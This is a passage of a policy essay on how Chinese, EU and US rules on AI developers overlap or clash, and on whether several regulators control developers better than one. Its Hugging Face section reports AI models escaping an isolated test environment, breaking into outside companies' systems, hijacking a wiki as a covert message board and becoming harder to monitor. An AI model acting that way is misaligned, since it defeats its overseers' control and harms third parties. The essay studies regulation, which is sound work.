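- promotion of terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information

Most countries restrict some content, such as the promotion of terrorism. A ban on damaging the country's image is more unusual, since it can cover accurate criticism of the government.

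A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities.

In China, services that can sway public opinion need an algorithm filing and a security assessment. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests for the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard with similar requirements followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A chatbot therefore cannot pass by avoiding Chinese politics altogether and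 has to answer many political questions in an acceptable way.

The labelling rules of September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the provider. The provider may supply a file without the visible label if a user asks for one, but it must explain the user's duty to label the content and keep a record for at least six months.

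### The EU's duties beside them

The EU's rules for models mostly concern what developers document and disclose, such as a model's design, its training process and the computing power used. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers of models with systemic risk to review their extra duties, which include tracking serious incidents and reporting them without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice gives signatories two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

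| Subject | China | EU | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Required values and prohibited topics | No equivalent in the rules for models | Separate versions |
| Before launch | Security assessment and algorithm filing for some services | Documentation, and notification of models with systemic risk | Duties add up |
| Training data | Lawful sources, which inspectors may ask about | Public summary and copyright policy | Duties add up |
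| Labels | Visible and hidden labels | Chatbot notice, labels and machine-readable marks | Duties add up, or separate versions |
| Incidents | Report unlawful content to Chinese authorities | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Duties mostly add up |
| Records held in China | Approval needed before foreign authorities receive them | AI Office may demand them | Possible true conflict |

The AI Act does not require a chatbot to answer political questions, which weakens the usual argument that Beijing's censorship demands clash with Europe's protection of free expression. If a chatbot in Berlin declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, it serves its users badly, but its developer has not breached the Act's duties for models. The nearest EU rule is in the Code of Practice, which treats large-scale harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A model that persistently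 misled Europeans might raise that issue, but one that only refused or changed the subject probably would not.

China's measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer in Hangzhou may lawfully offer people in Germany a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen freely.

The difficulty returns when one set of weights serves both markets. A developer can enforce content rules with a filter around the model, which it can switch off for foreign users. It can also train the model to give acceptable answers, but that affects every copy. If a Chinese laboratory trains its model to follow Beijing's political rules and then publishes the weights, it in effect applies those rules worldwide.

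### What remains in downloaded models

Filters are hard to tell apart from trained behaviour when a model is tested through its developer's own service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's API on 646 politically sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones, nearly all in Chinese. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". That message probably came from a filter outside the model, which someone running a downloaded copy would not encounter.

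*R1dacted* (2025) examines "local" censorship, meaning censorship by the model itself. It tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4 per cent. Because the prompts were selected for R1's censorship, this figure doesn't measure how often V3 censors political questions in general. But the large gap suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own later training.

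Censorship trained into one model can also spread to other companies' models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, notes that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models distilled from it. A developer that trains a new model on R1's answers may therefore unintentionally import Chinese content rules.

The language of the test also matters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models on requests about collective action, changing only whether a request referred to China, a foreign country or an invented name. The models deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, in 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent of those in English. Counting only outright refusals would miss these answers. China's limit on refusals may partly explain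 them, since a model that deflects a question has not refused it.

Censorship makes little difference to many commercial uses. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, a rate of 0.08 per cent. Fifteen of the 18 came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. According to the study, refusal rates hold only for the service used to access the model, so these figures may partly reflect the services' filters.

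A low compliance rate can also reflect political censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and with requests involving claims critical of China. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than ten percentage points when the claims were critical of China. The paper attributes part of two Chinese laboratories' low scores to censorship rather than caution about harm.

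Users can remove much of this behaviour. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have altered R1 without training it from scratch, and one reported that its edited version answered sensitive questions while largely keeping its benchmark performance. DeepSeek could presumably do the same and publish a separate international version, a late and fairly cheap fork. A Chinese company might still fear officials' reaction if it released, under its own name, a model that criticised the Communist Party, but that would be political pressure from its home government rather than a conflict between the Interim Measures and the AI Act.

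### Records stored in China

A true conflict is much more likely when the AI Office uses Article 91 of the AI Act to request records that a Chinese developer keeps in China. The developer must answer fully or risk a fine.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban is not limited to secret or personal data. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (roughly 600,000 euros) and the loss of a business licence.

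Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, has already faced this problem under another EU law. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission investigate whether money from foreign governments distorts competition in the EU. In April 2024 officials inspected Nuctech's subsidiaries in Warsaw and Rotterdam and sought employees' emails stored on servers in China.

Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* reports that the company cited Articles 31 and 36 of China's Data Security Law, as well as its laws on personal information and state secrets. The court refused in August 2024. It found no evidence that the European subsidiaries could not get the data from China, according to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that Nuctech's appeal failed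 in March 2025 because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent.

These rulings decided only whether to suspend the demand. The General Court heard the main case in mid-April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*. On 15 May, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's investigative measures unlawful and said that nobody may carry them out or assist with them. The ministry complained that the EU had demanded "broad and unnecessary information located within China", as translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*.

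Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, describes the result as a direct conflict. Nuctech's subsidiaries break Chinese law if they hand over the emails and EU law if they withhold them, unless the Chinese ministry grants an exemption or the Commission drops its demand. *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*, by Squire Patton Boggs, reads the same notice more narrowly, as protecting Chinese entities but not extending to the investigation of the EU subsidiaries. The firm also points out that the EU court did not need its remarks on Chinese law to reach its decision, so the judges in the main case have some room to decide differently.

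### China's 2026 rules on foreign jurisdiction

The Nuctech notice was the first use of State Council Decree 835, which China issued in April 2026 to counter foreign laws that it believes reach too far. The ministry must consider whether a foreign measure breaks international law, whether the regulated conduct has a sufficient connection with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. The connection test resembles the "genuine connection" in American foreign relations law. But the ministry may also consider any other relevant factor, which makes its decisions hard to predict.

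Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes what the decree allows once the ministry has identified a measure as unlawful. The government can put foreign organisations that help carry out the measure on a Malicious Entity List, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to trade or share data with them. Chinese citizens and companies can sue for losses. The ministry can also issue a prohibition order to a particular company. Squire Patton Boggs calls the Nuctech notice a prohibition order, but CMS's *State Council Decree 835* treats the notice as something different and reports that the ministry had not publicly issued any prohibition order.

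On 19 August 2026 the ministry made its second finding, about the Commission's investigation of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. As CMS explains, the ministry objected to demands for extensive information about activities inside China but did not dispute the EU's right to review the case. It did not specify which requests went too far, so a bank or supplier that receives a question from the Commission has to guess whether answering would be unlawful.

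A Chinese company can apply to the ministry for permission to comply with a blocked measure, explaining why it needs to comply and how much it wants to hand over. CMS found no public precedent showing how the ministry treats such applications.

China also has older blocking rules, which the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued in January 2021. MOFCOM's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021) covers foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese people and companies from doing normal business with third countries. Anyone affected must report the measure within 30 days. The ministry issued its first order under these rules on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese refineries. The order binds everyone in China, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A request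 from the AI Office would not normally restrict trade with a third country, so China would more likely use Decree 835 to block one.

In *China new rules on supply chain security*, Linklaters expects the Nuctech finding to matter for similar requests under other laws, including the Digital Markets Act. Nothing in the reported criteria would exclude requests under the AI Act.

### How much the AI Office needs from China

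The AI Office can avoid much of this conflict, because some of what it needs is already outside China. If a Chinese developer sends the required documentation to its authorised representative in the EU before anyone asks for it, the Office can get it from the representative without requesting data stored in China. The transfer to the representative might still need clearance if the documents contain what Chinese law calls "important data". For open-weight models, the Office can download the weights and run its own tests.

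The conflict is most serious for material that exists only in China, such as training logs, source code and internal test results. Incident reports could also create a conflict, because a Chinese developer might have to tell the AI Office about an accident within days but wait much longer for Beijing's approval to send the technical details.

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused an AI Office request because of the Data Security Law. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but does not name them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their special duties. These requests covered subjects on which a Chinese developer's only records could well be in China.

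The shortage of public documents from Chinese developers doesn't prove that a conflict exists. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found only one training-data summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. That summary suggests that Chinese law does not prevent publication. American developers' summaries were often vague, so ordinary reluctance to disclose may explain much of the shortage.

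### An American export order and European evaluators

The June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests how an American developer could face a similar conflict. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers must let the AI Office examine a model or face fines. Under such an order, most of the Office's staff would need an American licence to use the model, because they are foreign nationals.

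The clash did not happen in June, because the Commerce Department lifted the order a month before the AI Office gained its powers. Anthropic had also switched both models off for everyone.

A future order could be more troublesome if it left the model on sale in Europe. Suppose the Commerce Department approved some European banks to use a model but did not approve the AI Office. The developer would still have customers in the EU, and the Office could demand access after a serious incident at one of the banks. Giving access would break American law, and refusing would expose the developer to a fine under the AI Act.

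The developer could apply for a licence, the main exception on the American side. The Commission could help by appointing independent experts who are American citizens and work in the United States, though it might then be unable to receive some of their technical findings. The Commission can also choose not to impose a fine. The developer might argue that it should not be fined for obeying its own government, but the *Nuctech* ruling suggests that EU judges would be hard to persuade.

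### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He warned them that they could break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their data security to satisfy foreign governments. He cited Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. He also named the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act.

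For example, a company deceives its customers if it promises Americans that nobody else can read their messages, then secretly weakens the encryption because a foreign government asked it to. Ferguson also objected to companies applying foreign rules to everyone because that is simpler than separating their users. The FTC therefore treated the de facto Brussels effect as a possible breach of American consumer law.

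A company can usually obey both governments by applying the foreign rule only to foreign users and telling its customers the truth. Apple did this in February 2025, when it stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption in the UK, but kept it for American users, after the British government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data. The warning therefore mainly concerns duties that companies can meet with separate versions.

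Duties that affect training would be harder to confine to one country. Suppose a developer retrains its model to refuse some requests for political persuasion, to reduce the risk of mass manipulation under the AI Act. Americans would get the same refusals. To show deception, the FTC would have to prove that the developer misled them, which would be difficult if the developer had announced the change. To show unfairness, it would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and users who can switch to another chatbot can usually avoid such an injury.

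Section 5 contains no exemption for companies that follow foreign law. But the letters were warnings and did not accuse any recipient of a breach. They did not name the AI Act, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic received one. A conflict of this kind is only a possibility for frontier developers.

### How courts treat the conflict

China's decree and its 2021 rules are blocking statutes, laws that forbid people to comply with certain foreign laws or orders. The EU has had one since 1996, aimed mainly at American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. European companies can ask the Commission for permission to comply with those sanctions if not complying would seriously damage their interests. The GDPR similarly restricts what personal data companies may give foreign authorities. Under Article 48, a foreign court order to hand over such data is not enforceable by itself unless it is based on an international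 agreement.

Blocking statutes do not bind foreign courts, but a court may still defer to one out of respect for foreign law, a practice lawyers call comity. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that a French blocking statute did not stop American judges from ordering a French aircraft maker to produce documents. It told judges to weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether it is available another way, and both countries' interests.

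In 2021, an American appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese exporters of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to fix prices, which made it impossible to obey both countries' laws.

Mei argues that neither the EU nor China has an equivalent defence for companies acting under a foreign government's orders. In *Nuctech*, the EU court held that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use foreign law to excuse a breach of the EU's mandatory rules. Under this approach, a Chinese developer could not avoid an AI Office fine merely by producing a letter from the Chinese government.

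A German court has been more sympathetic. Someone asked a service provider whether American agencies had accessed their personal data, which the GDPR gave them a right to know. The provider replied that American secrecy law forbade it to answer. In June 2025 the Regional Court of Bonn accepted that the company could not obey both laws, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026). The court's reasoning depended on treating the United States as a democracy under the rule of law, so it might not help a company that relied on Chinese law. The reasoning of a regional court in a private dispute also does not bind the EU's judges or the Commission.

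Governments can resolve some of these conflicts by agreement. After Microsoft fought an American demand for emails stored in Ireland, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows agreements on direct access to electronic evidence. Mei notes that the EU and China have no comparable agreement, so companies have to deal with conflicting demands from the two one case at a time.

### How companies respond

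A company that expects a conflict can prepare for it, for example by keeping its European documentation in Europe or by putting its foreign business into a separate company with its own records. Separation works only if the subsidiary really has no access to the parent's data, and the EU court was not convinced that this was true of Nuctech's subsidiaries. Separation is also difficult for a frontier model, because a subsidiary in Dublin might sell the model while the engineers who know how it was trained work in Beijing.

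Companies can also ask one government for permission to comply, or ask the other to narrow its request or allow more time. Officials in Beijing can more easily approve the release of two test reports than of every email about safety. An open record of these efforts would help in an American court. The 2018 Restatement allows courts to excuse or reduce penalties for a company that faces severe punishment abroad and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

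Denying that the regulator has jurisdiction is usually a worse plan. DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority later blocked it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a review of the company's disputes with regulators, concludes that such denials rarely succeed and that early cooperation works much better.

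If none of this works, the developer has to leave a market or break one country's law. Most Chinese developers would probably obey Beijing and risk losing the European market. The AI Act's maximum fine is higher, at least 15 million euros compared with about 600,000 under the Data Security Law, but Chinese authorities can also close the company's business at home and prosecute its staff. The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no European assets.

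## Whether several regulators control a developer better than one

Governments rarely give a developer incompatible orders. Much more often, several governments ask about the same model or accident. Whether several regulators protect the public better than one competent regulator depends on how independently they work and whether they obstruct each other.

### The argument from redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau wrote the classic defence of overlapping agencies, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Public administration reformers at the time treated duplication as waste. Landau replied that engineers duplicate critical parts so that a machine can be more reliable than any single part in it. A car with two separate brake circuits, for example, can still stop if one leaks. Landau saw the same principle in the American constitution, which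 gives Congress, the president, the courts and the states power over many of the same matters.

Applied to frontier developers, the argument has four premises:

1. Different regulators miss different problems.
2. When one regulator cannot or will not act, another can.
3. Information that one government forces out of a developer helps the others.
4. The regulators do not all fail for the same reason.

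Regulators will often miss different problems because they look for different things. A data protection authority that examines a chatbot asks where the training data came from, while a security institute tries to make the chatbot write malware.

A regulator may be unable to act because its powers have a gap, or unwilling because it has grown too close to the company, a problem political scientists call capture. In a well-known aviation case, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the model's second crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, waited until 13 March. Passengers in much of the world were therefore protected from a third crash before Boeing's home regulator acted.

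When one regulator asks a developer a good question, other regulators benefit only if the first is allowed to share the answer or the developer publishes it.

Landau stressed the premise that parts fail independently, since a spare is useless if whatever breaks the original breaks the spare too. If three regulators each independently catch a given problem half the time, all three miss it 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so at least one catches it 87.5 per cent of the time. But if they can learn of a problem only when the developer reports it, and the developer reports only 60 per cent of problems, the share that at least one regulator catches falls to 52.5 per cent.

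| Arrangement | Calculation | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator that depends on the report | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| Three that all depend on it | 0.6 × 0.875 | 52.5% |
| Ten that all depend on it | 0.6 × 0.999 | 59.9% |
| Three that all depend on it, with reports arriving 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.875 | 70% |
| Three, one of which has its own source of information | 1 − (0.5 × 0.55) | 72.5% |
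| Three that all have their own sources | 1 − 0.125 | 87.5% |

Three regulators do better than one even when they share a source. Adding more regulators that share it cannot raise the figure above 60 per cent, but giving one of the three its own source, such as inspectors or whistleblowers, raises it to 72.5 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that each regulator works as hard as it would alone. Scott Sagan questioned a similar assumption about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), because people may relax when they know others are also watching. If each of three regulators caught a problem 20 per cent of the time, together they would catch it 48.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single regulator that caught it half the time.

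Splitting scarce experts between agencies could have the same effect. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph notes that few outside evaluators are qualified to do this work.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a control problem in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an agency, acts on a process, gets information back and decides what to do next based on its understanding of the process. Accidents can occur even when every part works as designed if the controllers' decisions are poorly coordinated, so adding a controller can make a process less safe.

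Several regulators may give a developer conflicting orders, as happened to the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. An air traffic controller told them to descend, while the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They obeyed the controller. A cargo plane on a crossing path was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two planes collided, killing 71 people.

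Each controller can also assume that another is in charge. In 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of a radar plane had divided responsibility for air traffic in the area among several controllers, and none of them was directing the helicopters when the fighters attacked.

Both faults have counterparts in regulation. A privacy authority might order a developer to delete users' prompts while a security regulator orders it to keep them as evidence. EU officials might leave an accident in California to the Americans, while US federal officials leave it to the state government. Landau's argument does not cover these problems, because both brake circuits in a car do the same thing, whereas two regulators may want a company to do different things.

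Aviation authorities responded to the conflict between controllers' orders and those of the collision-avoidance system by making clear that pilots must follow the system. The nearest equivalent in regulation is a lead regulator, which handles a case on behalf of the others, as Ireland's data protection authority does for many American companies under the GDPR.

Having a lead regulator reduces contradictory orders, but it makes enforcement depend on one authority again, which overlap was supposed to prevent. If the lead is slow, enforcement is slow everywhere, as Ireland's backlog of GDPR cases showed. The GDPR reduces this problem by letting another authority take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. Similar backup powers would suit frontier AI, though no country has agreed to let another lead on its behalf.

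### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests. In September, Google reported a similar incident with its Gemini model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

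The timeline below combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the Commission's steps described in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) and later reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices a model getting internet access that it should not have | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems | None |
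| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its own models with the break-in, tells Hugging Face and announces its role. It informs the Commission before going public | None |
| 31 July | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing | A request by letter |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers | |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests, to more than 30 providers | Article 91 of the AI Act |
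| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs | None |
| October | The Commission sends requests about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic | Article 91 |
| Mid-October | The FTC confirms that it has subpoenaed both companies | Consumer protection law |
| November | The Commission is seeking further details from both | Article 91 |
| Early December | The Commission is assessing the replies and may open formal cases | Fines possible under Article 101 |

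The Commission had no power to compel answers when it first heard about the incident. It learned of the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies chose to tell it. Foo (2026) quotes an official who said that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, would report more, and might face a more formal follow-up.

The early response in Washington came from Congress. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. They were concerned that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had apparently not noticed in real time. The letter set no deadline and did not compel OpenAI to attend.

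#### The first formal requests

The AI Office probably did not target OpenAI with its requests of 24 August, which it sent three weeks after getting its powers. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office, and the Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic received one.

One set of requests covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists several of the security questions. The Office asked how developers protected models from theft, including theft by another AI system, and how they secured their buildings and equipment. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitored use after release.

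By 11 September, the Commission's tone had hardened. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen observes that the Commission had not previously threatened a recall over particular accidents.

#### The later questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in mid-October in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control over models.

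The questions became more specific in November, when the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies may argue that the Act's research exemption covers their tests, so a case could also settle part of the dispute over internal models.

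The FTC had started its own investigation over the summer. CBS News reported that the agency's subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had to answer compulsory demands on much the same subject from both sides of the Atlantic.

#### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI made most of its publicly known changes before the October requests. By 26 August it had delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened isolation between its test environments and the internet. It also required automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

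OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions other than what they mark in the report. Their access still depended on OpenAI's permission.

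The order of events makes it unlikely that any regulator's formal demand caused these changes. The prospect of such a demand may have contributed, since OpenAI knew in July that the AI Office would soon be able to fine it. But OpenAI had strong reasons to act anyway, because its models had also broken into its own research systems.

### How the case for overlap did

#### Different gaps, and some identical ones

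California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", although only California's was in force in July. The three laws may not give three separate chances to catch a problem, because they define such an incident in the same words (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

Three of the shared definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident meets all of these conditions. If they are right, a developer could have a similar accident in 2027 and not have to report it under any of the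 three laws.

A country that copies another's law also copies its gaps. This is a drawback of the Brussels effect, since a country that adopts the EU's definitions word for word makes compliance easier for companies but loses the chance to cover what those definitions miss.

The EU's rules differ enough from the states' that having both helps. The AI Act's reporting duty, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, applies without anyone first having to prove deception, and Herbosch thinks it covered this incident. The EU's rules may not cover models that never reach the market, but California's law covers internal use.

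#### A regulator that can compel

The incident gives some support to the premise that one regulator can act when another cannot or will not. Congressional committees can subpoena companies, but the House subcommittee's leaders chose only to ask for a briefing. The EU was about to gain its own power to demand answers, which matters because developers differ in what they offer voluntarily. In May, before the AI Office had its powers, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026).

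This is evidence for having at least one regulator with legal powers, but it does not establish that several are better than one. The FTC's subpoenas show that an American authority could also compel answers under a general law once it decided to.

#### Information that stays where it is

Every government could read what OpenAI published in August, including those with no power to request it, but its answers to the Commission in the autumn are confidential. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries, but only with those that have agreed to protect it. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. They also criticise some American state laws for restricting what a state may share about developers' internal use of their models, even with the federal government.

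If a developer tells the AI Office about a flaw in its test environment, a Canadian regulator with no information-sharing agreement may have to wait for the developer to tell it too. The assumption that what one regulator learns will reach the others holds for published reports but is mostly a hope for confidential ones.

#### The same source for everybody

The case for overlap did worst on independence. Hugging Face's security team, rather than a regulator, detected the break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Outside researchers discovered this, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

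Regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington were in the same position as the three regulators in the example, all waiting for one report. Their information was also no better than OpenAI's own understanding. Staff saw early warning signs in May but did not make the significance of those signs clear to the managers who handled a related security problem in early July, so a prompt report from those managers would have left out the most important part.

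In this case, the independent sources were victims and outside researchers. The AI Office could learn more from such people through its complaint and whistleblower channels. In November several advocacy groups, European politicians and researchers asked the EU to go further and build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they use and what their tests found. In this case, that capacity would help more than another regulator sending the same questionnaire.

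#### Leveson's faults in practice

No regulator is known to have given OpenAI an order that contradicted another's. The regulators' requests overlapped, but all were for information, and a company can send the same facts to two governments.

Regulators are more likely to conflict when they order remedies than when they ask questions. In June, American officials pressed Anthropic to make Fable 5 refuse more requests that could help hackers. The House letter in July also raised the opposite problem, that a model's guardrails can stop defenders from using it to investigate an attack. One authority could order a developer to tighten a filter while another wanted hospitals' security staff to have fuller access. Two agencies in Washington could create this conflict as easily as two countries could, so it is more a reason to agree on remedies than a reason to oppose foreign regulators.

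The other fault, in which each regulator leaves the job to the others, is harder to detect because inaction produces few records. The public record contains no sign that the Commission held back because Americans were investigating. It seems to have delayed its formal request until October because both companies were already giving it documents informally. It made the request once it found those documents inadequate.

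### Grok's sexualised images

A publicly visible harm brought a much faster response. In the last days of 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women and in some cases children. They often did so by replying to a photograph on X, xAI's social network, so the results appeared in public.

| Place | What the authorities did in January 2026 | Basis |
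|---|---|---|
| India | On 2 January the IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its measures | Rules for online platforms |
| EU | The Commission ordered X to keep documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation on 26 January | Digital Services Act |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Both blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January and later restored access after assurances from X | Powers to block services |
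| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Online Safety Act |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop | State law |

These authorities relied mainly on laws about platforms and harmful content, and none used rules written for frontier models. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland joined them in February.

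On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, which mostly reduced the number of people who could do harm. On 14 January it announced two stronger measures. It would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It would also use geofencing to prevent people from generating such images where this was illegal.

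One fix was therefore worldwide and the other local. The worldwide fix protected people even in countries whose governments had done nothing. The local fix depended on the user's location, not the victim's, so a user in a country without such a law could still ask Grok to generate a picture of a woman in London. Geofencing meets each regulator's demand for its own territory more easily than it protects that country's residents.

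Even the announced limits did not fully work. Reuters journalists who tested Grok later in January still obtained sexualised images of people, including when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

Three of the premises for overlap look stronger here than in the Hugging Face case. The images were public, so the regulators did not all depend on a company report to learn of the problem. They also had different powers. Indonesia could block Grok overnight but could not examine how X assessed risks, while the Commission could demand internal documents but needed months to reach a decision. Governments also had different incentives. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its case, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would start using Grok, but California's attorney general could still investigate.

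Many authorities acted within two weeks, and advertisers and users were also angry, so it is impossible to tell which authority got X to act. The orders did not conflict, since everybody wanted the same images to stop. Regulators may find it harder to agree on other harms, such as political persuasion, where governments disagree about whether a restriction is protection or censorship.

The EU later went beyond orders to one company by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

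### Cutting duplication without losing the second check

Answering to several regulators takes staff time that a developer could spend on safety. After one accident, its engineers may have to explain the same events to the AI Office, the FTC and a committee of Congress, each with its own form and deadline. Even within the EU, a single event can trigger reporting duties under several laws, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. The Commission's guidance on high-risk systems is meant to keep these duties from overlapping.

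#### Shared report formats

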